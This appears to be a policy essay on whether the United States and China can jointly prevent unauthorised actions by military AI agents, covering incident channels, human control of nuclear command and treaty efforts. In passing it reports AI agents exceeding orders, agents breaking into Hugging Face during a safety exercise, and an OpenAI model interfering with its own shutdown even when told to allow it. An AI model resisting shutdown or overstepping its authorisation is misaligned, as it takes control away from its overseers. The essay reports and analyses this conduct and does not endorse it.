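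The danger to the other side comes largely from misunderstanding. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, gives the examples of an AI system launching a cyberattack against the wrong target and one country's autonomous drone ship colliding with another's. In both cases the victim would see the damage without knowing its cause. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, warns in a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026) that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent. Schelling thought that accidents lead to war through the decisions of leaders who do not know what has happened and think it too dangerous to wait.

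Rivals share an interest only in preventing failures that have effects across a border, or that involve weapons capable of such effects. If a Chinese AI agent sent a Chinese brigade's fuel to the wrong port, American officers might welcome the mistake.

Stokes and Remler think the two governments could agree on measures that prevent accidents without unrealistically constraining military innovation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* likewise says that common cause on AI risks "is not a concession". A permissive action link is a good example of such a measure, because it doesn't change the weapon's range or power. Authenticated orders and tamper-resistant logs for AI agents are similar. Requiring a person to approve each action is a harder case, because it may slow the agent down. Safeguards can also make a weapon more useful, because a general will rely more on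 an agent that obeys. A state that helps its rival build such an agent therefore reduces the risk of unauthorised actions but may strengthen the rival's forces.

How much military advantage a state gives up by adopting a safeguard therefore determines which of the three earlier tables applies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a shared dislike of accidents is not enough to make rivals adopt the safeguard.

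### The argument from Chinese authors

Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, describes the rivalry between the United States and China as a security dilemma, the political scientist John Herz's term for a situation in which each state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. She counts American export controls and investment restrictions among the causes, and says that China sees them as attempts to contain its development. She proposes that the two sides identify the subjects too sensitive for cooperation, stop adding to them, and work together on less sensitive ones such as safety principles and best practices.

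Her colleague Sun Chenghao hopes that talking about risk could turn technological competitors into "co-risk bearers". But he is cautious about military matters, where secrecy, mistrust and the difficulty of verification are obstacles. He wants the governments to deepen their existing agreement on principles in this area before starting substantive military talks or technical cooperation. That would postpone any exchange about locks or test results for military agents.

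Liu Chong makes a more specific proposal. He works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. In *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, available in English translation, Liu (2024) argued that if Moscow and Washington could establish a framework for such matters during the Cold War, Beijing and Washington should be able to do so now. 최, in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, describes what Liu suggested for AI just after the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel.

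Liu Chong wants the two countries to begin with a common vocabulary of risk. They would agree on how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. They could do this without adopting the same industrial policy or sharing core technology or model parameters. He thinks AI changes too quickly for a fixed line between safe and dangerous, so he proposes a system in which the response rises or falls with the risk, instead of abstract red lines.

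A sliding scale suits a changing technology, but two hostile governments would have to interpret it the same way during a crisis. Schelling argued in his work on limited war that limits hold best when they are simple and conspicuous. "No gas" is easier to keep than "some gas" because nobody has to settle how much, where and against whom. A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons is similarly simple, unlike an agreed level of dangerous autonomy.

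The ministry's connection with CICIR makes it unlikely that Liu Chong's proposal goes against the wishes of the security services. It also gives American officials a reason for suspicion, because he wants American companies, many of whose best models are closed, to take the lead in disclosing information about risks, and an intelligence service could use that information for other purposes. Earlier that month the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had written that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle", according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, but a ministry can want a military advantage from AI and also want safeguards.

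### The Party's own reason to want obedient machines

The People's Liberation Army answers to the Communist Party, and Mao's rule that the Party commands the gun is still its doctrine. An AI agent that acts without orders breaks this rule much as a mutinous general would. Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, comes close to making this argument in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2025). He wants the American and Chinese leaders to reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons to prevent "other people or machines" from making unauthorised decisions. He writes that the purpose is to secure the national leadership's "absolute control".

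Official Chinese statements also support this view. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi urged countries to keep AI "always under human control", according to Tsinghua CISS. In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that some may read the article as the journal's own view and that the article does not call for slowing down.

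However, the Party's doctrine requires obedience, which does not necessarily require human approval of each action. Leaders who distrust their officers might prefer to send orders directly to a machine rather than through commanders who could hesitate or refuse. They would then want authenticated orders and strict permissions from the top, but fewer people in between who might notice a mistake. The Party can also pursue obedient machines without any agreement, and it may not want to explain to the Americans how its orders reach its forces. The doctrine is a good reason to believe that Beijing wants controllable AI, but a much weaker reason to expect it to share its methods.

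### From technical exchange to limits on attack

Supporters of cooperation disagree about how much to ask for. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want a regular exchange in which government experts from each side would explain how they test models before release, keep them within safe environments and make them do what users intend. The two sides would not bargain or make their precautions conditional on each other's. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) would also begin with testing, including how best to organise red teams, the testers who try to make a model misbehave.

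MacCarthy and Schonander take as their model the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. In their account, each government already thought the policy was a good idea, and the two negotiated only when and where to announce it. Their list of topics includes cyber threats, help with making weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure, but not military command. The exchange would therefore reduce unauthorised military actions only if armed forces adopted the same tests and controls.

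Paul Triolo, an industry analyst whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, would go further and set up a crisis management mechanism. The two governments would define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, autonomous military escalation, biosecurity, the theft of models and their use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is more than the next phase of talks can achieve, and would postpone defining red lines until the two sides have regained some trust.

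A crisis mechanism must also give the caller a way to be believed. Suppose Chinese officials discover an intrusion into a military network and think there is a one-in-four chance it was an accident. An American official calls to say that an agent exceeded its orders. If a deliberate attacker would make the same call, the Chinese estimate should stay at one in four. Now suppose the caller also provides details that the Chinese can check. These details are always available after a real accident, but an attacker could fake them only one time in five. The chance that it was an accident rises to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2), or about 63 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why the content of the call matters more than its speed.

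In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a short template for such messages, covering the time of the incident, the sector affected, how confident the sender is about who caused it, any signs of forgery, and what the sender has done to contain it. The channel would help the two sides find out whether an anomaly was real and whether it was spreading, but it would not settle who was to blame.

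Governments would also have to decide which dangers to deal with first. Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019, completing 14 rounds by June 2026. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, offered this group three ways of ranking the military risks. One multiplies the probability of an event by the seriousness of its effects. Another counts the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system could cause a crisis. The third ranks systems by how soon they will be ready for military use.

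Under the first method, if a false nuclear warning would be 1,000 times as harmful as a mistaken cyberattack, it should come first as long as it is more than one thousandth as likely. But Sisson acknowledges that there is no widely accepted way to estimate such probabilities, so an error by a factor of 100 could easily reverse the order. Sun prefers to start with systems close to deployment while watching for others that might suddenly overtake them.

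Sisson's list also shows why common terms are needed. She puts "accidental/unauthorized" disruption or destruction among the ways governments use AI systems, and unidentifiable errors and malicious AI among technical failures. An agent that exceeded its orders could go under either heading. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who replied to her, wants the two governments to define these categories together. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* came out of the same dialogue, in which American and Chinese experts wrote parallel glossaries so that each side could see what the other meant.

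Kahl calls his proposals "no-regrets" measures. The two armed forces would exchange their testing procedures but not their code, and notify each other of exercises with drone swarms. They would also promise to require a human decision before any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, such as when fighters intercept a foreign aircraft. Limiting this promise to peacetime reduces the military disadvantage, because a few seconds' delay matters less to a pilot who is not expecting to fight.

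In September 2026, Sisson and Jiang proposed limits on attacks in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. As The Straits Times reports, Sisson would allow only humans to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might be unable to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack. Jiang wants red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, with protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He would also add a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments would not use the term for different degrees of autonomy.

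Sisson's rule concerns who gives the order, so a president who personally ordered an AI-enabled attack on Chinese nuclear command would comply with it. But the attack would break Kahl's suggested pledge not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command at all, and might break Jiang's earlier proposal that neither side attack the AI systems within nuclear command. These two proposals would prohibit some authorised attacks as well as unauthorised ones, so they would be more restrictive than Sisson's rule for any military that wants to keep such attacks available.

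### Whether a common fear leads to a common policy

Two governments can fear the same accident and still fail to act together to prevent it. Qi, who supports talks, concedes that recognising common risks is not enough to stop a cycle of actions driven by suspicion. The Center for American Progress reports that on 8 September 2026 the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States could not pause AI development because "the Chinese won't pause". He could believe that and still be as worried about the technology as Chinese officials are.

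The two sides also fear somewhat different things. After the summit of May 2026, Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Jiang shares that concern but also worries about American cyber operations designed to disable missiles before launch, which a protocol against terrorists would not address.

Supporters can reply that some measures do not require a common policy, because a state benefits from them even if its rival does nothing, and that others require only that the two sides communicate.

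| Measure | Does a state benefit from adopting it alone? | Could its rival detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Locks and tests for its own agents | Yes | Seldom, but there is little reason to cheat |
| Incident channel with agreed terms | No, it takes two | Yes, if nobody answers |
| Human order for cyberattacks on nuclear command | Partly, by avoiding retaliation for an attack it did not intend | Seldom |
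| No AI interference with nuclear command | Little | Only if it discovers the interference |

This reply is convincing for locks, tests and an incident channel. It also implies that talks matter less for locks and tests, which a sensible government would adopt anyway. For those two measures, talks mainly add knowledge, for example if American testers find a way for agents to fail that Chinese testers have missed. Cooperation adds most for an incident channel, because neither state can build one alone and neither gives up a weapon by building it.

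A common fear is not enough to make limits on attacks work, because a state that keeps the limits cannot easily see whether its rival does. Kahl points out that offensive cyber tools may sit on civilian as well as military networks, and that a drone or satellite with AI software looks much like one without it. Inspection close enough to tell the difference might expose secrets that an enemy could use.

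*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts that problems of commitment and domestic politics remain but argues that some other obstacles are overstated. It argues that armed forces absorb AI slowly even though the technology changes quickly, so an agreement made now could stay relevant for years. Because AI comes from private companies, some of its standards and tests are already public, and negotiators can refer to these more easily than to a secret programme. The first point is more persuasive for nuclear forces than for the rest of the military, given how quickly the Pentagon's AI portal spread, though largely for office work. Neither point helps a government check whether its rival is keeping a promise.

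It is also unclear how much the people making these proposals influence those who command the forces. Qi thinks unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts have tangibly affected policy. Jiang recalls that such talks drew attention to the danger of cyberattacks on nuclear command, but that these points did not appear in what the two governments later agreed.

Russia gets little attention in this literature. Kissinger and Allison concentrated on the United States and China as the only countries able to train the most advanced models, and Sun proposed that those two encourage Russia, Britain and France to adopt the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. But an army can cause an accident by connecting a mediocre model to a weapon. If such a model is more likely to exceed its orders, the United States and China have at least as much reason to care about Russia's safeguards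 as about each other's.

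## The view that rivalry leaves little room for agreement

Sceptics rarely deny that governments want their military AI to obey them, but they doubt that rivals can do much together to ensure it. Some think the rivals' interests conflict, because the side whose AI acts faster may win a war. Others accept that the interest is shared but would not rely on a rival's promise. A third group expects each state to control its own AI anyway, so that an agreement adds little and may make people careless. These claims can hold for different measures but not all for the same one, since a state that would adopt a rule for its own sake has no reason to break it.

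### If the faster side wins

Frudd (2026) writes in *Bessent* that President Trump told reporters "whoever wins SI wins" after he met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's PLA has sought AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than its enemies.

States that want speed could still reach an agreement. Slowing down equally might leave neither side at a disadvantage, which is why both states in the earlier tables prefer mutual restraint to mutual delegation. But a government that expects its machines to win may have different preferences. In the table below, the payoff for this government, the leader, comes first.

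| One side expects to win | Follower requires approval (R) | Follower delegates (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader requires approval (R) | 1, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Leader delegates (D) | 3, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader gets 2 if both delegate and only 1 if both hold back, so it does not want an agreement to hold back. Even perfect inspection would not change that. The follower does want the agreement, and would have to offer the leader something else in return. A follower that expects to overtake the leader soon will not want a lasting agreement either.

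These payoffs are plausible for combat but much less so in peacetime, when there is no battle for the faster machines to win and an accident harms both sides. A lead in software also would not make an accidental nuclear launch tolerable.

McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council, similarly distinguishes nuclear weapons from other military capabilities in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He approves of the 2024 statement that humans would decide on the use of nuclear weapons, but thinks this is probably "a class of one", because he sees no other military capability for which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

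McGuire wrote this in May 2026. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", a phrase that seems to cover more than nuclear weapons. But a government usually has days or weeks to decide on a major operation, so it gives up little speed by leaving that decision to a person. The harder cases are the quick decisions within an operation, such as when to intercept a missile or cut off an intruder. McGuire's claim may well be right for those, though he offers no evidence of how much the extra speed is worth.

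### If neither side believes the other

A state may sincerely prefer mutual restraint and still refuse to restrain itself first. In the assurance game, a promise of restraint is enough if the rival believes it, but the rival has little reason to. A government that secretly plans to delegate gets a payoff of 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival does not. It will therefore promise restraint just as an honest government would, so the rival learns nothing from the promise.

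Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, add that arms control would burden the United States more than China. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that Americans would more or less obey the rules because American law backs treaties, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own members did not. They also argue that China gains if everyone else slows down, because it is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them. They conclude that Beijing wants arms control for AI because it intends to cheat.

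Proponents of this view also think inspectors could not detect violations of an agreement, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no change in anything an inspector could count. As precedents, they cite Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty, which other governments knew about but did not punish, and the Soviet Union's compliance record, which they call extremely poor.

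The argument from American law is more convincing for companies than for armed forces. A company must worry about courts and shareholders. Courts seldom examine how the military runs a secret system, so any extra pressure on Washington to comply would come mostly from Congress, internal inspectors and leaks. The evidence that Beijing intends to cheat is indirect. Dodge and Hochberg rely on China's conduct in trade and on the German and Soviet cases, and cite no Chinese breach of an arms control agreement. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing the passage on inspection, and that they then edited the section.

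Those who hold this view mainly oppose agreements that limit what AI can do. A rule requiring every military AI agent to have an authenticated order would not hold back American research or help China catch up. It would put the United States at a disadvantage only if obeying it slowed American forces and China ignored it.

In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, a paper for the German think tank Centre for European Policy (cep), Küsters and Conradie (2026) make a similar argument about unequal burdens, although they want much stricter human control. In their view, a commitment that a rival cannot check is "cheap talk", because it gives the rival no basis for changing its own behaviour. If Western forces properly review each target and Chinese and Russian forces do not, only the Western forces are slowed down.

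The goal for the American Maven system in 2024 was reportedly 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, with each person making one every 72 seconds, which implies 20 people. If a rule required a proper review of each decision, and that took ten minutes, the same output would require 167 people. An enemy with 167 reviewers and no such rule could approve about eight times as many targets.

Approving more targets does not necessarily make an army more effective. Küsters and Conradie point out that mistaken strikes waste munitions, harden opponents and reduce a country's international support, so reviewing targets partly makes up for the effort it takes. They also argue that democracies must avoid unlawful civilian deaths whatever their enemies do. They would therefore keep human control even without an agreement, but they doubt that this control will survive politically unless governments can show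 that rivals are bound too. They propose commitments that outsiders could at least partly check, such as publishing test results and reporting incidents.

### The same suspicion in Beijing

Many Chinese officials and commentators think the United States would use safety rules to protect its lead. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In a July 2026 speech, Xi called for human control of AI and also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Washington had cited national security to justify its export controls.

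McGuire reports that leading PLA strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They think Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Dodge and Hochberg draw the opposite lesson from the same history, that the Soviets cheated and the Americans kept their word. Both groups conclude that their own country should be careful about signing arms control agreements.

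American negotiators say they met this suspicion in Geneva in 2024, at the first official US-China talks on AI. McGuire says that Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese side "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". Both accounts come from the American side, and a Chinese diplomat might reply that the controls were the greatest threat to China's AI industry and that it would have been odd to ignore them. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023) doubted that Washington could persuade Beijing to help build a system of AI arms control while enforcing one aimed at China.

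Center sees some changes since 2024. More Chinese researchers take the risks seriously, and having capable models of its own has made China more confident. But he thinks Beijing may also see an opportunity to sell its models around the world while Americans argue about whether to slow down. China's official position is that the new dialogue should follow principles of respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

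Whether these suspicions are justified depends on the rule. A cap on computing power could preserve the American lead, and a pause that only American companies observed could end it, but a shared definition of an AI incident would do neither.

Küsters and Conradie say that Russia's military depends on foreign open-weight civilian models, which anyone can download. If the United States and China agreed to restrict such models, Russia would lose models it relies on. Moscow would then have its own reason to see AI safety as a way for the two leading countries to stay ahead.

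### An agreement that changes nothing

Talks about obedience may be a waste of time if each government will make its own agents obedient anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander, who want talks, say the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons announced a policy each side already favoured. If they are right, the statement supports the case against talks.

Self-interest may not be enough, however, because a state does not bear all the damage its agents cause. Suppose a safeguard costs each of two states $10 million and prevents $6 million of expected damage at home and $8 million in the other country. Neither state would buy it alone. If both agreed to buy it, each would spend $10 million and avoid $14 million of damage, leaving it $4 million better off. But each would be $8 million better off if only its rival paid. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so the agreement would need some way to detect cheating.

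An empty agreement can also do harm if people rely on it. Suppose a rival's agents cause ten accidental intrusions a year, and suspicious defenders catch nine of them. If a declaration by the two governments cuts the number of accidents to five, but the defenders relax and catch only three, two intrusions get through instead of one.

The Shenzhen understanding leaves room for such a mistake. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says the two leaders agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but then limits the ban on autonomy to major actions. The first part, if it covers every decision, would rule out a great deal of automated defence, most of which the second part would permit. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news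 agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

An American officer could therefore believe that a person oversees every Chinese drone, while his Chinese counterpart believes that China has only promised not to let a machine start a war. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, gives a similar warning about crisis lines in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Kimmel recalls that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to use a telephone link set up for crises, but the PLA did not connect the call.

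So far there is little sign that the Shenzhen understanding has made Washington complacent. Bessent said the two countries would keep competing, and the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met.

### Safety through a technological lead

Many American sceptics want the United States to stay ahead, protect its own systems and negotiate from strength. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China can step back from the battle*, quotes and criticises an American aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump said he had gone into his November trip from a position of "unmatched economic and diplomatic strength". He returned with a promise of "joint guardrails" on AI, but no details, and said he wanted China to be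 able to buy only older chips.

Bessent argues that Chinese models are dangerous and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. A lead can help defenders because a better model finds more weaknesses in software. Dodge and Hochberg note that in April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across all major operating systems and browsers. If China is eight months behind, as McGuire estimates, the United States may have about eight months to repair such flaws before Chinese models can find them, but the lead does not protect software that it leaves unrepaired.

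But Bessent also claimed that any AI-based attack comes from the Chinese models, which is not true. VOA reported in October 2026 that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. A lead over China does not protect the United States from accidents with its own agents, and rushing to keep that lead could make them more likely. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to go "as quickly as possible", but they also cite tests in which an OpenAI model interfered with its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the testers had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

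McGuire also sees the American lead as a way to get an agreement eventually. He thinks tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. In his view, Beijing would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on both sides, and would keep to them because better American models could detect cheating. He rejects letting China catch up and hoping that it complies, or waiting for a disaster comparable to the Cuban missile crisis to change its mind. Dodge and Hochberg do not foresee such an agreement. They want the United States to act without its adversaries' cooperation and deny them the technology as broadly as possible.

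China's behaviour over nuclear weapons is a reason to doubt McGuire's prediction. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and that this gives China less motivation to accept limits. Kimmel thinks that China is racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position, and that it may do the same in AI. McGuire could reply that China expects to catch up in warheads, whereas he wants an AI gap that China has no hope of closing. But if the pressure fails to produce that gap, it may only make each side more suspicious. In the assurance game, a state that becomes less confident of its rival's restraint has more reason to delegate.

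### What talks can do without trust

Supporters of talks reply that communication and common terms can help even governments that do not trust each other. McGuire partly agrees. VOA reports that he told a panel that the limited results of the September 2026 summit might be close to the most the relationship could accommodate, but that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying that even tighter export controls would not rule out cooperation on safety.

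The industry analyst Paul Triolo expects that one likely reason to use the new incident channel would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Under his proposal, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Such a threshold could be informative even if neither side believes what the other says, because silence could otherwise mean almost anything. If American officials know that one of their AI agents has broken into a Chinese network and do not report it as agreed, their silence will count against them when the Chinese find the intrusion.

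*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports another argument from former American officials, that talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That may persuade a sceptic in Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to reveal less. Triolo accordingly thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information. The Korea Times column sets a similar but more reciprocal aim, that each side should see enough of the other's fears and its response to them to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness.

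This reply is a good answer to the claim that agreements add nothing, at least for an incident channel. It answers the claim about trust only for information the other side can check or safely ignore, which excludes promises about attacks on nuclear command. The claim that interests conflict still holds wherever speed could decide a battle, because a telephone call does not make waiting less risky for a commander.

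Experienced negotiators seem to see similar limits. Kimmel asked former participants in official US-China talks to rate twelve possible topics for an AI dialogue. They gave only two a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. Experts from unofficial dialogues on AI safety were more optimistic about nearly every topic.

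## The view that human control should be required by treaty

UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the International Committee of the Red Cross, a coalition of campaign groups called Stop Killer Robots and about 100 governments want all states to set the rules together, in a treaty that requires human control over the use of force. The supporters and critics of US-China talks, by contrast, mostly assume that the leading military powers will set any rules. The treaty's advocates are mainly concerned with autonomous weapons, whose attacks a commander may well have authorised, so the treaty would only partly deal with unauthorised actions.

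### The case for a treaty

In a video message to a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, Guterres called autonomous weapons "merciless". He also warned that letting them kill would mean "crossing a moral red line", according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

The Red Cross also has a practical objection. Georgia Haines, one of its legal advisers, told the American broadcaster NPR that these systems do not understand context as people do, so the risk that they will misidentify a target is very high. A drone might, for example, recognise a rifle without recognising that the man holding it is trying to surrender. Better software could resolve this objection, since someone who worries only about mistakes should accept a machine that makes fewer of them than soldiers do, but the moral objection would remain.

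Supporters also argue that a bargain among great powers leaves out the people most exposed to these weapons. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) lists Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars as places where their use is growing. People there have no part in talks between the United States and China. The Trump–Xi understanding on major military actions would not protect a Sudanese town from a drone whose owner had made no such commitment. This is a good argument for including more states, but a treaty helps the town only if the drone's owner or supplier joins it.

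Their last argument is that governments drop voluntary pledges when they become inconvenient. The recent history of such pledges gives them some support.

### Voluntary declarations from 2023 to 2026

The United States announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in the Netherlands. The declaration is not legally binding, but it commits governments to safeguards that can detect unintended behaviour and switch off a deployed system that shows it. This addresses unauthorised action more directly than most of the later debate about autonomous weapons. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage from the November 2023 version. More than 50 governments endorsed the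 declaration, but China and Russia did not.

Support among the great powers then declined. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the Blueprint for Action at the second REAIM summit in Seoul in 2024. China, which had endorsed the declaration in The Hague, did not sign it. At the third summit, in Spain in early 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed an agreement on putting the earlier principles into practice.

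| Voluntary text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM declaration, The Hague, 2023 | Joined | Joined | Did not join |
| US Political Declaration, 2023 | Joined | Did not join | Did not join |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | Joined | Did not join | Did not join |
| Pathways to Action, Spain, 2026 | Did not join | Did not join | Did not join |

None of this proves that the United States has abandoned the safeguards it endorsed in 2023, because a government can refuse a new text and still follow an old one. But the US position changed after an election. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", and his January 2026 strategy for military AI called for removing bureaucratic barriers. Leaving a treaty takes more than a change of policy, because a government has to withdraw formally and in public. Even so, ThePrint reports that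 several European states recently withdrew from the treaty banning landmines because of Russian threats.

Limits set by companies have proved no more durable. Anthropic refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass domestic surveillance. According to Hiebert, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk on 27 February 2026 and reached an agreement with OpenAI the same day.

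### The two-part rule

The Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict all others. Since 2021 it has proposed limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of a weapon's use, and the situations in which armed forces may use it. A person would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off.

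A Harpy sent to attack radars in a remote area for an hour could satisfy these restrictions. The treaty would ban a drone that searches for people to attack, even if it never mistook a civilian for a soldier. It would also ban a weapon whose generative model might rewrite the mission in ways users could not foresee, whatever its target.

The ban on unpredictable weapons is the part of the treaty that would do most to prevent unauthorised actions, because a weapon that oversteps its orders has usually done something its users did not expect. But predictability is a matter of degree. If a drone stays within its limits on 999 of 1,000 test flights, negotiators have to decide whether it is predictable enough to be allowed. Two governments could also test the same drone in different conditions and reach different conclusions.

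The ban on targeting people is simpler, which by Schelling's reasoning should make it easier to keep. But its boundary is also hard to draw, since a weapon that looks for tanks will kill the people inside them. The Red Cross would restrict such a weapon but not necessarily ban it.

### The votes in New York

The United Nations General Assembly cannot impose a treaty, but its votes indicate how much support one has. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), 156 states backed a resolution in 2025 that urged governments to finish a draft "with a view to future negotiation".

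In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations. Five voted against it (the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea) and nine abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The vote was in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state. Two of the opponents, the United States and Russia, are the largest nuclear powers.

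The Assembly adopted a separate resolution in 2025 on the risks of using AI in nuclear command. The United States and Russia also voted against that one. The United States had already stated, with China, that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, so a government can accept a principle and still oppose letting other states write the rule for it.

### The Geneva talks and the great powers' reasons

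Negotiations on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The treaty has separate protocols on particular weapons, such as booby traps and blinding lasers, and supporters of mandatory human control want to add one on autonomous weapons.

Efforts to ban autonomous weapons failed at the previous review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), in 2021, because Russia, the United States and others resisted, Stern reported in *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025), but left open whether it would be binding. Guterres and the Red Cross had called for a treaty by 2026, and Stop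 Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the experts would spend three more years gathering ideas without negotiating anything.

The experts agreed on their report on 4 September 2026. It defined lethal autonomous weapons, affirmed that the laws of war apply to them, and required "control and human judgment" to ensure that their use complies. Austria said that a few delegations had made sweeping changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The best record of what each government said the following week is an automatic, unofficial transcript of a preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

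Russia told that meeting that existing law fully covers weapons with AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or bans. It also said that autonomous weapons have large advantages and can reduce the harm that the laws of war are meant to limit. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its form. Under such a rule, Russia would judge its own compliance.

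The American delegate praised the report and said the experts needed more time to explain how existing law applies to these weapons, and when a state should review one it has modified. The United States wanted several more years of work, with specialised subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. By November, according to IBTimes UK, it had proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines. In 2021 it had similarly argued that a non-binding text would clarify what the law requires and encourage responsible behaviour. The United States thus favours common standards more than Russia does, but it too avoids new obligations.

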